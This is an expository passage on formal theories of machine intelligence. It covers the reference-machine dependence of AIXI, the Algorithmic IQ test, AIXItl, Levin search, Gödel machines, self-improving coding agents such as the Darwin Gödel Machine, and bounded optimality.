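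Suppose the ordinary prior has 1% of the weight of the added environment. AIXI is then about 99% sure that deviating from the chosen policy leads to "hell", so it values deviating at less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the chosen policy's expected value is above 0.01, AIXI follows it. While it does, the added environment and the ordinary prior give the same predictions, so no observation can shift the balance between them. AIXI could learn that the threat is empty only by deviating, and it doesn't deviate because it expects hell.

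Leike and Hutter apply this to predicting a computable sequence of bits for a reward of 1 per correct bit, a task that should be easy for any version of AIXI. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI earns 1/3 per cycle, less than the 1/2 it would earn by tossing a coin. The trap fails only if the agent values nothing beyond the next reward, because the prospect of a bad future then doesn't affect its choices.

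An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the ordinary measure. An unmodified AIXI also scores almost 0 if the measure is changed to give nearly all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Any agent that starts differently then scores almost 1. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine.

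For agents with a fixed lifetime, another machine makes every policy optimal. It reads the first bits of each program as a key, one bit per cycle, and flips the agent's action in each cycle where the bit is 1. All keys are equally likely, so whichever of its two actions the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive either one. The agent's choices therefore have no effect on its expected reward.

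Dropping the weights altogether doesn't solve the problem. As the last section proved, every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so comparing policies environment by environment never places one above another. The environments in that proof are small machines with finitely many states, so restricting the comparison to much simpler environments doesn't help.

How much this matters in practice depends on how contrived the bad machines are. Requiring a machine to imitate ordinary ones with a short translator does not exclude the dogmatic machine. If the ordinary prior has 1% of the added environment's weight, the translator takes 7 bits. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to describe both the ordinary machine and the dogma, but a dogma as simple as "do nothing" has a short description. The paper concludes that AIXI "may still serve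 as a gold standard for AI", but only relative to a chosen machine.

### Looking for a natural machine

Most replies accept the mathematics and try to show that some machines are more natural than others. Legg and Hutter had suggested limiting the number of states and symbols, which would at least exclude machines with an elaborate bias built in. The physicist Markus Müller imagined a random walk from machine to machine, in which a step is more probable if the translator for it is shorter. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, the machines it visited most would have a claim to be natural, but Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring short translators in both directions, but object that someone still has to choose the machine to translate to and from.

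Another reply is to choose questions on which reasonable machines agree. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed the C-test in the late 1990s. It consists of puzzles such as "a, d, g, j, …", to which the answer is m. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than the others, so a modest change of machine rarely changes the right answer. According to Legg and Hutter, people who took the test got intuitively reasonable results. They object that the test is passive, because the person or program never has to act to find something out. The trouble with the dogmatic prior, however, comes from acting.

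One could also drop the score and require only asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter point to BayesExp, an agent with extra exploration that meets this standard on average over time in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. This is an advantage, but an agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap where every action is equally bad, because from then on no agent could do better. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

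Bennett (2022) sees the result as a reason to replace AIXI. He grants that AIXI may be the only mathematical account of general intelligence backed by formal proof, but objects that it is incomputable and that its performance is subjective. His alternative formalism is meant to fix both problems, and he supports it with a proof, a simple implementation and experiments. In effect, he treats the dependence on a reference machine as a fault in the theory, whereas Müller and Legg treat it as a problem that a better choice of machine might solve.

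### The Algorithmic IQ test

Whether an ordinary, unrigged machine gives sensible rankings is partly an empirical question. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a test of this, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness's reference machine extends BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Two move a pointer along a tape, two raise or lower the number in the current cell, two read input and write output, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Any string of these symbols with matching loop markers is a program, which makes it easy to generate programs at random. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's latest action, along with earlier ones. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled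 to lie between −100 and +100, and the next is the observation.

Computing K for each environment would be hopeless. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test had needed over 2 trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. They avoid the problem by drawing programs at random, symbol by symbol, until an end marker comes up. Short programs turn up more often than long ones in just the right proportion, so the weight 2^-length takes care of itself. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled programs:

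```
AIQ(p) = (1/N) × Σ (reward of p in one trial with program i), for i = 1 to N
```

Because of the halting problem, no procedure can weed out every program that would run for ever. Legg and Veness give each program 1,000 steps per cycle and discard it if it needs more. About 90% stay within the limit. They also discard programs that never read the agent's actions or never write anything. One further bit determines whether the sign of all rewards is reversed. Each environment is then as likely as the same environment with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected AIQ of exactly zero.

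Sampling is noisy, so Legg and Veness put much of their work into getting a precise estimate from a limited number of runs. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that lucky and unlucky results partly cancelled out. They also grouped programs by length and by certain patterns of symbols, then took more samples from the groups in which results varied most. This grouped sampling alone made the test about four times as efficient. To compare two agents, they gave both the same programs, so that neither could win by drawing an easier set.

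They tested six agents, with 10,000 sampled programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Place in trials of 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI | learns a model of the environment and plans ahead by random simulation, as an approximation of AIXI | 1 |
| HLQ(λ) | as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate | 2 |
| Q(λ) | as Q(0), but also passes credit back to earlier actions | 3 |
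| Q(0) | learns the long-term value of each action after each observation | 4 |
| Freq | tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations | 5 |
| Random | acts at random | 6, with a score of zero |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials every learner's score fell, and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking while the others kept their order. Its model of the world is the richest of the six and the slowest to learn. So a more powerful agent can score lower if it has too little time to learn, and a ranking depends on the length of the trial as well as on the machine.

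Varying MC-AIXI's settings also made it possible to separate the effects of planning and modelling. More planning effort per action consistently raised its AIQ. Letting it learn from longer stretches of history helped up to a depth of about 8 and then seemed to make no further difference, although the error bars were too wide to be sure.

The results were qualitatively the same with 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of the usual 5, and with the reward and observation written in the opposite order. But these are small changes to a single language, and Legg and Veness say that they have only one data point on the choice of machine. BF was the first and only machine they tried, so they did not pick it to get the expected order, which gives the result some weight. The test shows that a simple machine can rank simple learners sensibly, but it doesn't bound how much the ranking could differ on another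 simple machine.

Legg and Veness hoped that very powerful agents would escape the problem, since AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. The dogmatic prior, published four years later, casts doubt on this, because an agent that never acts against its dogma during practice gains no evidence against it before the test.

Other choices of environment can produce surprising rankings. Legg and Veness report on a test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that used small worlds with 3, 6 or 9 states and random connections between them. People did no better than simple table-based Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that this happened because the worlds' random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

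### Weighting what matters

If the ranking depends on the environments, one can try to choose relevant ones. Legg and Veness also considered doing this through the choice of reference machine. On a machine like the programming language Lisp, environments built from lists would have short programs and so count for more. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would favour environments like the real world, but they set the idea aside because such a machine is hard to build.

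Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book in which Hutter's article appeared, had proposed a more direct approach. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) argued that people and practical AI systems combine some universality with specialisation for particular goals and environments, and that a useful measure should reflect both. He was not hostile to Hutter's ideal, and Legg and Hutter mention his claim that a system he was building could, given enough resources, do arbitrarily well by the order relation.

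He called his first measure pragmatic general intelligence. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a later book-length paper of his, restates it as follows, with the notation slightly simplified:

```
Π(p) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(p, μ, g, T)
```

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T. The first factor, ν(μ), is the environment's weight, which the evaluator may choose freely. The second, γ(g, μ), is the goal's weight in that environment. Legg and Hutter have no such factor because in their model the environment's rewards define the goal. The third, τ, is 1 if it makes sense to judge progress on that goal over a period of that length and 0 if not, so a chess player's score need not depend on a single move. V is the agent's expected reward for pursuing the goal during that time.

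Goertzel's measure makes the choice of weights explicit. If an evaluator of household robots gives kitchens more weight than abstract sequences, others can see this and dispute it, whereas a preference hidden in a reference machine is hard to spot. However, two evaluators with different weights have no common scale. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of any particular culture or species. Goertzel gives up that goal, though after the 2015 results it is hard to argue that the original measure had reached it.

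Goertzel also measures how broadly an agent does well, separately from how well it does. He measures breadth with entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. He multiplies the agent's result in each context by that context's weight, scales the products to add up to 1 and takes their entropy. A machine that can only play chess has a breadth of 0 because all its success is in one context.

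Breadth alone is a poor measure of ability, as the two-button example shows. If the three environments have equal weights and the agents use equal computing resources, the learner's results of 1, 1/2 and 1/2 have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The random agent gets 1/2 in each environment, for an entropy of about 1.58 bits. It counts as broader because its results are more even, although it does no better than the learner in any environment. Goertzel wanted the measure to draw a rigorous line between "general" and "narrow" AI, but such a line must also take the level of performance into account.

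### Should thinking cost anything?

Neither the Legg–Hutter measure nor the AIQ test lowers an agent's score for using more computation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) notes that two agents that always act alike get the same Legg–Hutter score, Υ, even if one needs infinitely more resources to choose its actions.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if limited resources are a basic fact about the world, the definition need not mention them, and if they are not, it would be odd to deny that an immensely powerful new kind of computer was intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain is smaller. They regard efficiency as a key goal of AI research, but not as part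 of what intelligence means. Speed of learning does affect the score, because an agent that learns sooner collects more reward. The AI researcher François Chollet later built his own measure around efficient learning.

The problem with leaving resources out is clearest in a proof by Leike and Hutter. Suppose each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99. The first 1,000 cycles then account for all but about 0.004% of the total weight. A table that listed AIXI's action for every history of up to 1,000 cycles, and repeated one fixed action after that, would score within about 0.00004 of AIXI while learning nothing. No physical computer could store such a table, but this doesn't affect its score. Legg and Hutter openly accept this sort of consequence. They do not care whether an agent that succeeds across a huge range of environments does so with a clever algorithm or by looking up the answers.

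Goertzel's second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides each term of the first by Q, the amount of computation the agent used to achieve the result. Q combines time, memory and energy, and if an agent's consumption varies, the measure averages over the possible values. Dividing by Q reduces the giant table's score to almost zero.

Simple division is also flawed, because it very strongly favours agents that use little computation. In the two-button example with the original lengths, the learner scores 0.328 and "always A" scores 0.266. If the learner uses 25% more computation than "always A", its efficient score is the lower of the two. A real learner would probably use many times more computation than a program that repeats one action. MC-AIXI could easily lose its first place in the AIQ test under the same division, since it used by far the most computation there. *The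 General Theory of General Intelligence* mentions the alternative of treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives and looking for agents that cannot improve on one without losing on another. This avoids a fixed exchange rate between reward and computation, but it again leaves many pairs of agents unranked.

Penalising computation also removes AIXI from the top of the ranking. No finite amount of computation is enough to run AIXI, so it has no positive efficient score, and the best agent must be one that a real machine can run.

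## What happens when time and program length are limited?

AIXI ignores running time. Hutter illustrates this with a message encrypted by RSA, a standard cipher whose public key is the product of two large secret primes. An agent that has the public key needs only the rule "find the two primes, then decrypt". This rule is a short program, so AIXI could learn it from a few bits of evidence, even though running it would take an impractical amount of time. Hutter regards this separation of learning from computing as one of the theory's key insights because it makes an elegant theory possible, but a theory of agents that can run has to account for running time.

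Hutter's own attempt is AIXItl, where t is the maximum number of steps a candidate program may use per cycle and l is the program's maximum length in bits.

### Programs that rate themselves

The obvious approach is to include in the agent's mixture only environment programs of at most l bits that respond within t steps. Hutter worked this out and found the result uninteresting in practice. In chess, the agent would beat any player that searches all moves by brute force within t steps, but such a player is very weak if t is reasonable.

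AIXItl limits the agents instead and keeps every computable environment. It runs all candidate policies of at most l bits and follows the most promising one. Ideally, it would compare policies by their expected future reward under the universal prior, but no program can compute this. Hutter therefore requires each candidate to output, in every cycle, an action and a claim, which is a number estimating the reward the candidate would collect from then on.

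A bad program could claim an enormous expected reward, so AIXItl admits only programs for which there is a formal proof that, after every possible history, the claim is no higher than the program's true expected reward. The claim may be too low by any amount.

Such programs exist because the expected reward can be approximated from below. It is a sum over environment programs, and if rewards are never negative, running another program never lowers the total. If a policy runs this calculation for a fixed number of steps and reports the total so far, that total cannot overstate the expected reward, and this can be proved from the policy's code alone. With more steps, the reported total gets closer to the best achievable value.

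AIXItl prepares before it meets the environment:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program needs more than t steps in some cycle, stop it and set its claim for that cycle to 0.

It then repeats three steps for as long as it lives:

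4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Read the environment's response and return to step 4.

The two-button example shows how the selection can go wrong. The expected rewards below follow from the original program lengths, and the claims are invented.

| Candidate | Expected reward | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
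| B twice | 0.69 | 2 | no valid proof, so step 1 removes it |
| B first, then switch if unpaid | 1.23 | 1.2 | highest remaining claim |
| A first, then switch if unpaid | 1.62 | 0.5 | remains, but has a lower claim |

AIXItl presses B, although the ideal agent would press A. The program with the best plan cannot establish within t steps how good its plan is.

### What the theorem guarantees, and at what cost

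Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program that has at most l bits, uses at most t steps per cycle and has a validity proof of at most l_P bits. AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any of them. The costs are, up to constant factors:

```
time per cycle:    t × 2^l
set-up time:       l_P² × 2^(l_P)
length of AIXItl:  log(l × t × l_P)
```

AIXItl is a short program because it generates its candidates instead of storing them, but its running time has a factor of 2^l because there can be up to 2^l candidates. The table shows how long it would take to run every candidate for a single step on a computer that does 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

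| l | Candidates | Time for one step each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about a millisecond |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | two weeks |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 200 | 1.6 × 10^60 | 5 × 10^34 years |

A hundred bits is about twelve typed characters, and a useful program would also need far more than one step per cycle.

The set-up takes even longer, because a proof about a program has to mention the program and is typically much longer than the program itself. Even with l_P = 200, which is very short for a proof, checking all the strings would take about 2 × 10^39 years on the same computer. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the time bound, and he expects a direct implementation to work in toy environments at best.

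AIXItl falls short of what Hutter had hoped for. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, his 2000 paper, describes the best conceivable result as an agent that runs within t steps and is at least as intelligent as any other agent that does. AIXItl is, by its own standard, at least as good as the agents that use t steps, but it needs up to 2^l times as many steps. The theorem does not rule out another program that does better with that larger number of steps.

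One program counts as "effectively" at least as intelligent as another if its claim is at least as high after every history, so the theorem directly compares only claims, not rewards. Hutter points out that some programs may choose good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them, and AIXItl need not match those programs. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, choosing good actions is ever completely separate from justifying them, but accepts that a program's justification might not translate into an estimate of expected reward. Other programs may never overstate their expected reward and still be excluded because the proof of this is longer than l_P bits or doesn't exist.

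Switching between programs causes another problem. Suppose a program correctly claims in cycle 1 that its plan will bring a reward of 10 later, but runs out of time in cycle 2 and has to claim 0. If a second program then claims 1, AIXItl follows it and may lose most of the 10. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game in the middle, where continuing another player's strategy is very hard. He expects little trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, like a series of chess games, because a better player can take over between them.

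### A price for every step

AIXItl treats all programs that meet its limits alike, whether they take two steps or t. Leonid Levin had found a more graduated way to charge for time in the early 1970s. His method, now called Levin search or universal search, applies to the problems that McCarthy studied, those where a test can confirm a correct answer. McCarthy's simple solver gave every input the same number of steps before raising the limit. Levin's gives a program more steps the shorter it is, and works in phases:

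| Phase | Steps for each 1-bit program | Steps for each 2-bit program | Steps for each 3-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

In phase i, a program of n bits gets 2^(i−n) steps. The programs' weights of 2^-n add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. If some program of n bits finds and checks the answer in T steps, the whole search therefore takes at most about 4 × 2^n × T steps. Adding one bit to the program's length raises this bound as much as doubling its running time. The search therefore finishes running a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps (2^n × T is about 1 million) before a 5-bit program that needs a million steps (2^n × T is 32 million).

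The searcher doesn't have to know n or T in advance. For a given solving program, the factor 2^n doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can be enormous. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, puts the typical slowdown at far more than 10^1000. He also explains that Levin search cannot simply replace AIXItl, because an agent can test a whole-life policy only by living that life, and so could test only one.

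Hutter found a way to replace the multiplying factor with a one-off addition to the running time. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* starts with a program that solves a problem correctly but perhaps slowly. It searches for proofs that other programs compute the same function within a stated time, and runs the one with the best proven time so far. According to Schmidhuber, this is as fast as the fastest provably correct program, apart from a factor barely above 1 and an added constant that doesn't depend on the input. The method could remove the factor 2^l from AIXItl, but Hutter admits that the added constant would be even larger.

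The prior can also take computing time into account. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute by any method. His definition is more elaborate, but a simplified version would divide each program's usual weight by its running time. A 20-bit environment that takes 10^12 steps would then weigh about as much as a 50-bit environment that takes 1,000, whereas the universal prior gives the 20-bit environment about a billion times more weight.

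With the speed prior, a computable method can make near-optimal predictions. Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots before its tank is empty. If the speed prior describes its surroundings, the robot can predict them without an incomputable sum over all programs. AIXItl restricts the agent but not the environment, whereas using the speed prior means assuming that the environment itself is quick to compute. If the environment required long calculations, the predictions would take longer to improve.

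### The Gödel machine

Levin search, Hutter's algorithm and AIXItl all use a search procedure that never changes, so the slowdown it causes is permanent. Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could also replace its own search procedure. He called it the Gödel machine, after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorems used formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, or even AIXItl. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's complete initial code, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, which typically adds up the rewards expected over the rest of the machine's life. If the hardware is a Turing machine, the axioms state how its tapes, heads and states change at each step.

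The search looks for a piece of new code together with a proof of a statement of this form:

```
utility of switching to the new code now  >  utility of carrying on with the old code
```

When the machine finds a proof that new code would be better, it runs that code, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The code can even change the utility function, but only if the change is provably better according to the old one.

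Keeping the old code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already contains the value of every better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and a consistent set of axioms would not prove it. Schmidhuber calls the resulting rewrites "globally optimal", but the theorem shows only that rewriting now is better than waiting, given the axioms, not that the new code is the best possible program.

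This design needs no separate time limit, because every step spent on proofs is part of the machine's single lifetime. To save steps, the initial proof searcher applies Levin search to programs that write proofs. A short program can print a very long proof, which AIXItl would reach only after trying all the strings of that length.

Some useful proofs may be easy. Suppose the machine starts with AIXItl in an environment where each press of a lever brings a reward, and the axioms include this fact. AIXItl would spend a very long time on its set-up without pressing the lever. A short proof shows that interrupting the set-up to press the lever brings more reward. Similarly, to justify code that doubles the speed of the proof searcher, the machine only has to prove that the gain outweighs the few steps the change takes, without calculating its exact future reward.

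For most changes an engineer might want, there may be no proof that the change is an improvement. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a Gödel machine with unlimited resources must ignore some good rewrites. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. They can't be certain without one, but engineers regularly make unproven changes, test them and keep the ones that work.

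Rewriting has another limit that no choice of axioms removes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the proof searcher and all the code it may write as parts of the state of one larger computation. If a program can carry out each part of that computation with the available resources, a single program can carry out the whole with the same resources. Proving that a rewrite raises utility therefore does not prove that the machine can now decide questions beyond those resources. The rewrite may make the machine much faster, but the machine still cannot solve the halting problem.

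In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber considered how to implement a Gödel machine, but nobody is known to have built a complete one.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but dropped the proofs. Their agents are Python programs built around a fixed large language model. They argue that nobody can prove in advance whether a change to such an agent will help. A new testing tool, for example, may seem an obvious improvement but confuse the model.

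The system begins with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and goes through four steps in each round:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test runs and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent add that feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
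4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues took their tests from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. To save money, they tested each agent on 10 tasks first and moved it on to larger sets only if it did well enough.

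After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The successful changes were ones a human programmer might make. One let the agent view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another had the agent attempt a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt.

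Two comparison runs tested the design. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents never affected how they were changed. Progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system had no archive and always built on its latest working version, so a bad change made later progress harder. Zhang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent and found two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded both.

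The improvements carried over to other models and to another benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the run, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

That last result matters because a SWE-bench score is doubtful evidence on its own. Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark is probably in the training data of large models, so a model may have seen some of the solutions. This cannot easily explain a rise from 20% to 50%, since the model was the same before and after, but better tools might have helped it reproduce fixes it had already seen. The gain on Polyglot, which they consider less likely to be in the training data, is harder to explain that way.

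The system can change much less of itself than a Gödel machine can. It cannot change its model, its tests, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because that is also a programming task.

### Successors in 2026

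This line of work has grown quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces it from Gödel Agent, a system that alters its own code while running, through the Darwin Gödel Machine to the Huxley–Gödel Machine. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, from a group at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, uses a different method to choose parents. An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce good offspring, so the system rates each agent by the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passed 7 of 10 tests, but it and its descendants together passed only 17 of 50, while another agent passed 5 of 10, and it and its descendants passed 35 of 50. The Huxley–Gödel Machine would usually choose the second agent.

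*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the system's designers proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that it could simulate a Gödel machine if it had access to the true value of this family measure. In practice the system has only an estimate from a limited number of tests, so it doesn't inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee.

*Hyperagents* (2026) questions the link between programming skill and self-improvement, since an agent that gets better at a task other than programming may get no better at changing its code. Hyperagents therefore combine the part that does the task and the part that produces new agents into one program, and the system can rewrite both. This comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that improves its own way of improving, though still without proofs.

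*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits its code. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Comparing attempts should help distinguish a general weakness from a one-off failure. The paper compares the system with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, giving both the same model, the same starting agent and 200 test runs.

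| System | Language model | SWE-bench Verified, start → end | Polyglot, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (o3-mini for the Polyglot tests) | 20.0% → 50.0% | 14.2% → 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 73.3% | 50.8% → 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% → 78.3% | 50.8% → 93.2% |

The Darwin scores come from different numbers of tasks, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. But the 2026 starting agent scored higher on SWE-bench before any rewriting than the best Darwin agent did after 80 rounds. Much of the improvement in final scores probably comes from better models or better starting code.

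The Mendel system beat the Huxley system by three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and by about nine on Polyglot. Without comparisons between agents, the Mendel system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley system, even though it had a kind of evidence that the Huxley system lacks. This suggests that differences of a few points are within the noise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeated runs and that public benchmarks may overlap with the models' training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the Mendel agent evolved on Polyglot improved from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley agent fell to 13.3%.

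A proof would have shown in advance, given the axioms, whether a change was an improvement. Testing shows this only for the tasks tested, and chance can affect the results, but it can be used on changes about which nobody can prove anything.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed a different target, five years before Hutter's first version of AIXItl. They objected to the standard method in AI, which was to define the perfect action and then look for faster ways to compute it. A chess program built that way will eventually choose the right move, but may take 10^50 times too long. They also considered an agent that chooses the best amount of thinking for each decision, but that choice takes thinking too and can be harder than the original problem.

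Their solution was to stop asking for the best action and ask for the best program. Given a machine M and a set of environments E with probabilities, an agent is bounded-optimal if it runs

```
the program p, among all programs that M can run, with the highest V(p, M, E)
```

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs p in those environments. Thinking time needs no separate penalty. If the program thinks for too long, the world moves on and the result is worse.

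The definition depends on a distinction between computable and feasible behaviour. Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right output, and feasible on a machine M if some program for M produces it at the right moment. Perfect tournament chess is computable, since a program could search every line of play to the end, but it isn't feasible because the program would run out of time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected result in a tournament, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify which.

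The best program can be identified for simpler machines. The main example is a machine that sorts letters. It reads the postcode on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives, at a time it cannot predict. The machine has several recognition methods, some quick and rough, others slow and accurate. Its program is a list of methods to run in order, and when the next letter arrives, the machine uses the best answer it has so far.

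In a small worked example, three methods take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish before the deadline. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second method has only a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so running it alone gives an expected reward of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2-second method | 0.16 |
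| 5-second method | 0.25 |
| 7-second method | 0.21 |
| 2-second method, then 5-second method | 0.25 |
| 2-second method, then 7-second method | 0.21 |

No order of the three methods is worth more than 0.25. The best program depends on the machine. On hardware twice as fast, the most accurate method alone would be worth 0.46 and the middle one alone 0.38, so the old program would no longer be the best.

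Russell and Subramanian proved that efficient procedures can find the best list of methods for several kinds of deadline. In a simulated letter sorter with 40 methods, the best list did about 7% better than the best single method at the most productive letter rate, with no extra computing power. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular, because a quick answer was always ready when a letter came early.

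Bounded optimality and AIXItl both involve comparing all the programs within some limit. AIXItl makes this comparison itself in every cycle, so it exceeds the limit on its candidates by a factor of up to 2^l. A bounded-optimal agent runs one program and never exceeds its machine's limits, but somebody has to find that program beforehand, and the definition doesn't count this work. In that respect, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a search for a bounded-optimal program, by trial and error and for one set of programming tasks.

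The giant table that scores almost as well as AIXI on the Legg–Hutter measure is also ruled out, because it is too large for any real memory and so isn't among the programs that M can run. A smaller table that does fit may still score highest if the environments are simple enough. Russell and Subramanian would accept that result, since they care about what an agent does and not whether it reasons.

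The designer still has to supply E. If E contains all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, the best program depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does. For their simulated letter sorter, Russell and Subramanian assumed a pattern of arrival times and a curve linking each method's accuracy to its running time. The designer of a real sorter could measure both and correct the assumptions.

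For machines more complicated than the letter sorter, finding the exact optimum is usually hopeless, and the result would change with every small change of hardware. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare sorting algorithms. A program meets this standard if, on sufficiently hard problems, it does as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. This lets designers build large systems from parts that are each good enough. But the definition sets no limit on the constant, so it allows factors as large as the 2^100 that makes AIXItl unusable.

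## How close have working systems come to the ideal?

AIXItl aims to be at least as good as every rival program, which makes its running time impossible. Another way to build a working agent is to replace each incomputable part of AIXI with something fast and accept that the agent will fail in many environments. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) did this in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* for both parts of Hutter's equation, the weighted sum over programs used for learning and the alternation of maximum and average used for planning. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, later came first in the long trials of the Algorithmic IQ test.

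### Small trees in place of programs

MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the environment programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of the history from the last few bits. The agent starts at the top of the tree and takes one branch if the latest bit was 0 and the other if it was 1. It does the same with each earlier bit until the branch ends. The tree stores counts there of how often 0 and 1 have come next after the same bits, and the agent uses these counts to make its prediction.

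Each tree has a code, with a 1 for every point where it branches and a 0 for every point where it stops before the maximum depth. A tree with a code of n bits gets the weight 2^-n, as a program does under the universal prior. If the maximum depth is two, there are five trees:

| The prediction depends on | Code | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| no earlier bits, only the overall counts | 0 | 1/2 |
| the last bit | 100 | 1/8 |
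| the last bit, and the one before if the last was 0 | 110 | 1/8 |
| the last bit, and the one before if the last was 1 | 101 | 1/8 |
| the last two bits | 111 | 1/8 |

At depth six there are already more than 200 billion trees, and Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. They could still average over all of them exactly, thanks to context tree weighting (the CTW in the name), an algorithm from data compression. It stores a single large tree and, at each point, gives equal weight to stopping there and to branching further:

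```
weighted probability at a point =
    1/2 × (probability from the counts at this point)
  + 1/2 × (weighted probability at the 0 branch × weighted probability at the 1 branch)
```

The value at the top is the weighted average over every tree. A new bit changes only the points along one path, so at depth 96 an update involves about a hundred points, however many trees there are.

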